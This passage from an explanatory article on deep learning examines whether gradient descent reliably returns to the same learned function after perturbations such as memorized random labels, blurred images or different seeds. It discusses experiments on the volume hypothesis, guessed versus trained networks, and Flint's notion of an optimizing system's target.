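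With plain SGD, a ResNet-18 that started this way learned to classify every CIFAR-10 training image correctly, about as quickly as one that started from fresh random weights. But it classified 56.0% of test images correctly, compared with 84.8% for the network that started from random weights, so the two networks disagreed on at least 28.8% of the test images. Both had the same architecture, images and learning rate schedule.

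Liu and colleagues then repeated the experiment with three common additions to plain SGD. Data augmentation randomly crops and flips the training images. L2 regularization penalizes large weights. Momentum carries part of each step into the next.

| Training method | Test accuracy from a fresh start | Test accuracy after random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Plain SGD | 84.8% | 56.0% |
| With L2 regularization | 87.4% | 83.2% |
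| With momentum | 89.2% | 89.0% |
| With data augmentation | 93.4% | 89.4% |
| With all three | 95.3% | 95.3% |

Each addition repaired most of the damage by itself, and all three together removed it. But equal accuracy does not prove that the functions are the same. Two networks that are each wrong on about 4.7% of the images could disagree on about 9.3% of the images if they made entirely different mistakes.

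Augmentation and regularization change the loss, but momentum changes only how training moves across it. Momentum's effect therefore shows that the algorithm, not just the loss, can affect which function comes back. Step size may be part of the explanation. With the momentum of 0.9 that Liu and colleagues used, steps on a steady slope eventually become ten times as long as they would be without momentum.

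They also measured how far the weights moved, as a multiple of the length of the final weight vector. Plain SGD moved the memorizing network by only 0.21, compared with 0.95 from a fresh start, so it seems to have changed the weights just enough to fit the correct labels. With all three additions the figure was 12.4, which they take as a sign that training escaped far from the bad start. But a ratio of 12.4 is possible only if the starting vector was at least 11.4 times as long as the final one, so much of the movement may be regularization shrinking the weights.

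### Blurred images early in training

Training a network on poor images for a while can also do lasting damage. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, compared this with childhood cataracts, which can permanently impair vision even if surgery removes them. They trained image classifiers on blurred CIFAR-10 images for different numbers of epochs (passes through the training data), then on sharp images for another 160 epochs, so every network had the same amount of training on sharp images.

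If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the final error rose to as much as three times its normal level. In another version of the experiment, the blur always lasted 40 epochs but started at different times. It did the most harm when it started around epoch 30, while the network was still improving quickly, and little or none when it started much later.

In the main experiment, the learning rate fell by 3% every epoch, so a network switched to sharp images late in training had to adapt with smaller steps. Resetting the toy network after its learning rate had dropped caused the same problem. But Achille and colleagues found a similar pattern with a constant learning rate, so smaller steps cannot be the whole explanation.

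They looked for the cause in the Fisher information, which measures how strongly small changes to the weights affect a network's output. In a normal network, this information was concentrated in the middle layers, which handle details of intermediate size. After 100 epochs of blur, more of it was in the upper layers, and it stayed there after the images became sharp.

Achille and colleagues doubt that the blur pushed the network into the basin of one bad solution. If it had, final accuracy would have depended on whether the network escaped, but accuracy declined smoothly as the blur lasted longer. They suggest instead that the network passes through narrow regions of high curvature during training and has difficulty going back. But a loss surface with many basins of gradually worsening quality could also produce a smooth decline.

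### Why random noise would miss these failures

Replacing a network's weights with fresh random ones is about as large a random perturbation as one could make, since it erases everything the network has learned. Liu and colleagues found that plain SGD's final test accuracy varied by only about 0.2 percentage points across five random starts, but was 28.8 points lower when training started from weights that had memorized random labels. Someone who tested recovery only from random weights would miss this drop and conclude that training reliably returns to the same test accuracy.

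The direction of the change explains the difference, not its size, as was true for the toy network with 99 extra weights. Learning random labels moved the weights by 0.87 times their final length, and learning the correct labels from a fresh start moved them by 0.95. Memorizing labels makes many coordinated changes to the weights that independent random numbers would almost never reproduce.

The blur experiment shows the same contrast in the data. Replacing the images with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them, although it destroyed far more information. Achille and colleagues explain that a network trained on noise learns nothing about real images, while one trained on blurred images learns that images have no fine detail and later has to unlearn this.

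Some structured perturbations do no lasting damage, though. Networks recovered quickly from upside-down images and from consistently swapped labels, such as every cat being labeled a truck. Swapped labels leave the categories intact, and a network can correct for the swap by changing its last layer. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, each copy of an image had its own random label, so there were no categories to learn.

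### Agreement between language models

Results from language models give more support to the idea that training returns to the same function. *PolyPythias* (2025) adds 45 pre-training runs to an existing family of models, giving ten random seeds at each of five model sizes. Training was largely stable across seeds, with some exceptions, as measured by task performance, internal representations and the path of the weights. But similar task performance is only a partial test of whether the function is the same, because BERT networks with nearly identical scores followed different rules.

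Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025), in *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, compared the predictions themselves. At each point in a text, a language model gives every possible next token a probability. If two models assign probabilities p and q, one can measure their disagreement by the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

D = Σ p(token) × log₂[p(token)/q(token)]

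The sum runs over all possible tokens. If one model gives two tokens probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3, and the other gives them 0.5 each, the divergence is about 0.12 bits. It is zero only if the models make identical predictions.

Fehlauer and colleagues averaged this measure over tokens and seeds, and found four phases. The models began with nearly uniform predictions, quickly became more alike, then sharply diverged, and finally slowly reconverged. Larger models reconverged faster, and the smallest never did. Models agreed more reliably on frequent tokens and function words, such as "the" and "of", than on rare tokens and words that carry more of the meaning.

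So training can take much longer to return to the same function than to return to low loss, and it may return only partially. A test that ended during the divergence phase would show the runs growing apart, even if they later reconverged. Averaging over all words could also hide disagreement about rare ones.

A structured perturbation can target a single ability. *Large Language Models Relearn Removed Concepts* (2024) concerns models that regain concepts after researchers prune those concepts and retrain the models. Function returns here in a narrower sense, because a model could recover one concept while changing in other ways. It could also rebuild the concept using different neurons. If using the concept lowers the loss on the retraining data, gradient descent would tend to restore it even without any record of the old solution.

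### Finding networks by guessing

If nearly all low-loss networks computed the same function, training would not have to steer toward that function, because lowering the loss would almost always produce it. One way to test whether they do is to find low-loss networks without gradient descent, by choosing random weights until a network fits the training data.

Chiang, Ni and colleagues did this in *Loss landscape is all you need*, using a small image classifier with more than 10,000 weights. The task was to distinguish two classes of image, given 2 to 32 training examples. They drew every weight at random between −1 and 1, kept the networks that classified all the training examples correctly, and tested them on 10,000 new images.

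Chiang and colleagues showed that the architecture of these networks could fit all its training examples and still misclassify all 10,000 test images. But when they compared guessed and trained networks with similar losses, the two did about equally well. They concluded that good solutions occupy more of the weight space than bad ones, an idea known as the volume hypothesis.

The comparison depends heavily on matching the losses. Most guessed networks had higher losses than trained ones, and SGD did much better when the losses weren't matched. Since larger weights alone can lower a classifier's loss, Chiang and colleagues also rescaled the weights before comparing.

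Peleg and Hein (2024), in *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture*, argued that the experiment had put SGD at a disadvantage. Initial weights between −1 and 1 are unusually large for this network. By the time the network classifies every example correctly, its outputs are so large that the loss is tiny and SGD almost stops. With smaller initial weights, SGD keeps improving the solution. Smaller weights don't help guessing, because rescaling a layer of this network does not change its classifications.

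They compared 2,000 networks of each kind, all correctly classifying the same 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the large initial weights, SGD averaged 83.6% accuracy on test images and guessing averaged 82.8%. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3%. On this tiny dataset, SGD therefore found functions that were unusually good for low-loss networks, so the loss surface alone cannot explain its success.

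Guessing is practical only for tiny datasets. Coin tosses match the labels of 16 examples about once in 65,000 tries, and those of 32 examples about once in 4.3 billion. Random networks do not behave exactly like coin tosses, but finding one that fits the data also becomes much harder as the dataset grows.

### Counting networks with larger datasets

In *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026) used a technique from physics to test datasets too large for guessing. Each weight in their networks was either −1 or 1, so a network with 75,958 weights had 2^75,958 possible settings. A computer changed a few weights at a time and recorded the training and test accuracy of each new setting. It became less likely to accept changes that led to pairs of accuracies it had often recorded before, which pushed it towards rare pairs. From the record, Pakman and colleagues could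 estimate how many settings produced each pair.

They could then ask what test accuracy is most common among settings that fit all the training data. For their basic network on the MNIST handwritten digits, the answers were:

| Training examples | Most common accuracy among fitting networks | Accuracy with gradient descent | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 |
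| 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 |
| 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 |

The gap shrinks as the amount of data grows. This helps explain why guessing did poorly in Peleg and Hein's experiments, while another team, using more data, found that typical low-loss networks did about as well as trained ones. Pakman and colleagues report the same overall trend for a second dataset, Fashion-MNIST, and for deeper and wider networks, though the gap for the deeper network on MNIST rose from 8.3 to 12.6 points when the number of examples increased from 300 to 600.

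Whether gradient descent's advantage shrinks also depends on the measure. With 30 MNIST examples, a typical fitting network made 1.7 times as many errors as one from gradient descent, and with 600 it made 2.2 times as many, so by this measure the advantage grew. On Fashion-MNIST the advantage shrank by both measures, with the ratio of errors falling from 1.7 to 1.4. These results come from small networks with two-valued weights, so they are weak evidence about the size of the gap in a modern language model.

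### How often SGD reaches each function

Average accuracy may not show which functions the networks compute. In *Is SGD a Bayesian sampler?* (2020), Mingard, Valle-Pérez and colleagues estimated the probability of each function. They treated two networks as having the same function if both gave the same yes-or-no answer to every example in a chosen test set. For each experiment, they trained between 10,000 and a million networks until each fitted the training data, then counted how often each set of answers appeared.

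They compared these frequencies with the probability of getting the same function by guessing. If P(f) is the probability that random weights produce the function f, and P(S) is the total probability of all functions that fit the training data S, then for any f that fits the data

P(f | S) = P(f) / P(S)

Suppose only two functions fit the training data, and random weights produce one once in a million draws and the other once in a billion. Someone who keeps drawing random weights until a network fits will get the first function about 99.9% of the time. These probabilities form a Bayesian posterior, which is why the paper asks whether SGD is a Bayesian sampler.

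The two sets of probabilities were closely correlated for several architectures and datasets, and for variants of SGD such as Adam. Among functions that fit the training data, the probability under guessing varied by hundreds of orders of magnitude. SGD mostly found the small number of functions that were also likely under guessing, and these tended to be simple and have low error. Mingard and colleagues conclude that trained networks generalize mainly because of the relation between weights and functions, not because of a special property of SGD.

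They also describe the share of runs that reach a function as a measure of the size of its basin of attraction. On their account, a function usually has a large basin because many weight settings compute it. If a strongly perturbed run returns to a function with a large basin, the likelihood ratio is close to 1, so the return is almost no evidence of anything beyond descent, even though the function is only one of an enormous number of possible functions.

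There are two reasons for caution. Mingard and colleagues estimated the guessing probabilities with an approximation that is exact only for infinitely wide networks, and Peleg and Hein, as well as Pakman and colleagues, question whether it applies to practical networks. Mingard and colleagues also identified functions by their outputs on a limited test set, so two BERT networks that gave the same answers to ordinary sentence pairs would count as the same function, even if they disagreed on every HANS pair.

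### A theorem about random solutions

Madhow and Wang (2026), in *Deep lifts*, proved that guessing can work without any help from an optimizer. They consider a large ReLU network of width W and depth D, and imagine drawing its weights uniformly from all the settings within a fixed range that fit the training data. If a smaller network of width w and depth d can also explain the data, then with n examples the chance of a wrong prediction on a new input is, with high probability, at most about

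wdWD / n

apart from logarithmic terms and factors that depend on the number of inputs and outputs.

The proof relies on the many weight settings that make the large network behave like the small one. The large network's spare weights can vary without much effect on its output, so these settings fill an enormous volume of weight space. With enough data, this volume is far larger than the volume of settings that fit the examples but predict badly.

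Suppose the large network has width 1,000 and depth 10, and a network of width 10 and depth 3 explains the data. Then wdWD is 300,000, while the large network has roughly ten million weights. The number of examples needed depends much more on how simple the explanation is than it would if every weight required its own evidence.

The theorem concerns random draws, not SGD, so it does not guarantee that SGD will find a typical solution. If good solutions also dominate the volume for the images Liu and colleagues used, memorizing random labels led SGD to one of the rare bad ones. Where SGD ends up can depend on where it starts, just as a ball released at the edge of a small pit can roll into it even if most release points lead to the largest valley.

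Other work on guessing has produced mixed results, especially about width. Chiang and colleagues, and later Pakman and colleagues, found that wider networks did better when their weights were guessed. Peleg and Hein found that width had almost no effect on guessing, and attributed its benefit to SGD. *Do Neural Networks Need Gradient Descent to Generalize?* (2025) proves that for matrix factorization, a simplified relative of neural networks, guessing gets worse with width and falls behind gradient descent, but improves with depth. The architecture therefore cannot provide the same benefit on every task.

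### Dividing the credit

Changing the algorithm and the data one at a time does not give a single right measure of how much each contributes, because the split depends on which we change first. With Pakman and colleagues' basic network on MNIST, accuracy rises by 60 points between a random fitting network with 30 examples and gradient descent with 600. If we add the data first, the data account for 46.5 points and gradient descent for 13.5. If we switch to gradient descent first, it accounts for 30.2 points and the data for 29.8. Both calculations are correct, and they differ because the contributions overlap.

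The data affect the result partly by changing which solutions are common. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) proposes that networks trained on small datasets miss the best solutions because those solutions occupy little volume on the small dataset's loss surface. Adding examples changes the surface and therefore which minima are large. If so, under the volume hypothesis the result depends on both the architecture and the data, because both shape the surface.

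There is also some evidence that the choice of optimizer matters less than the use of a neural network. *Understanding Generalization through Visualizations* compares 13 methods of training the same image classifier, 11 of them gradient-based. All 13 generalized far better than a linear model, though some did better than others. But none of these runs started from a network that had memorized random labels. From that starting point, test accuracy differed by 33 points between plain SGD and SGD with momentum.

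When both the loss and the function recover after a perturbation, the two recoveries could have different causes. Gradient descent is mostly responsible for reaching low loss, since random guessing would almost never find a network that fits 50,000 images. Once the loss is low, the architecture and data may largely determine what the network does with new inputs, at least after a random start.

### Whose target is it?

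Flint counts the whole computer as the optimizing system, including the architecture and the data in its memory, so this division of credit is not a serious problem for Flint's account. If nearly every run ends with the same function, that function can be a target of the system even if it appears nowhere in the code, like √2 in the square-root program.

The claim that gradient descent itself has the function as its target is harder to defend. The same update rule finds one function with clean labels and another with random ones, and it can find either a good or a bad function for the same clean labels, depending on where it starts. The LessWrong post *how to think about overparameterized models* explains why the starting point matters. When a network has k parameters and N numbers to fit, the perfect solutions typically form a surface with at least k − N dimensions, and the initial weights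 largely determine which point on it training reaches. For the network with output abx, this surface is the curve ab = 2.

Every point on that curve gives the same function, but in larger networks, points with similar loss can give different functions. Juneja and colleagues found curved paths between their two groups of BERT networks on which the loss stayed nearly constant while performance on the HANS pairs got much worse. If the loss is exactly flat along such a path and descent responds only to the training loss, it has no tendency to move toward any particular point on the path. Where it ends up then depends on its starting point, its noise and features such as momentum.

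The target also depends on which perturbations we allow. For plain SGD on CIFAR-10, a function with about 85% test accuracy is a reasonable target if the perturbations are random initial weights. If they also include starting weights that have memorized random labels, the target set must also include functions with 56% accuracy. With augmentation, regularization and momentum, runs from both kinds of starting weights reach about 95%, so the full training method has a larger basin of attraction for good functions than plain SGD. By Flint's standard, that makes it the stronger optimizing system for this target, although all these runs fit the training images almost perfectly.
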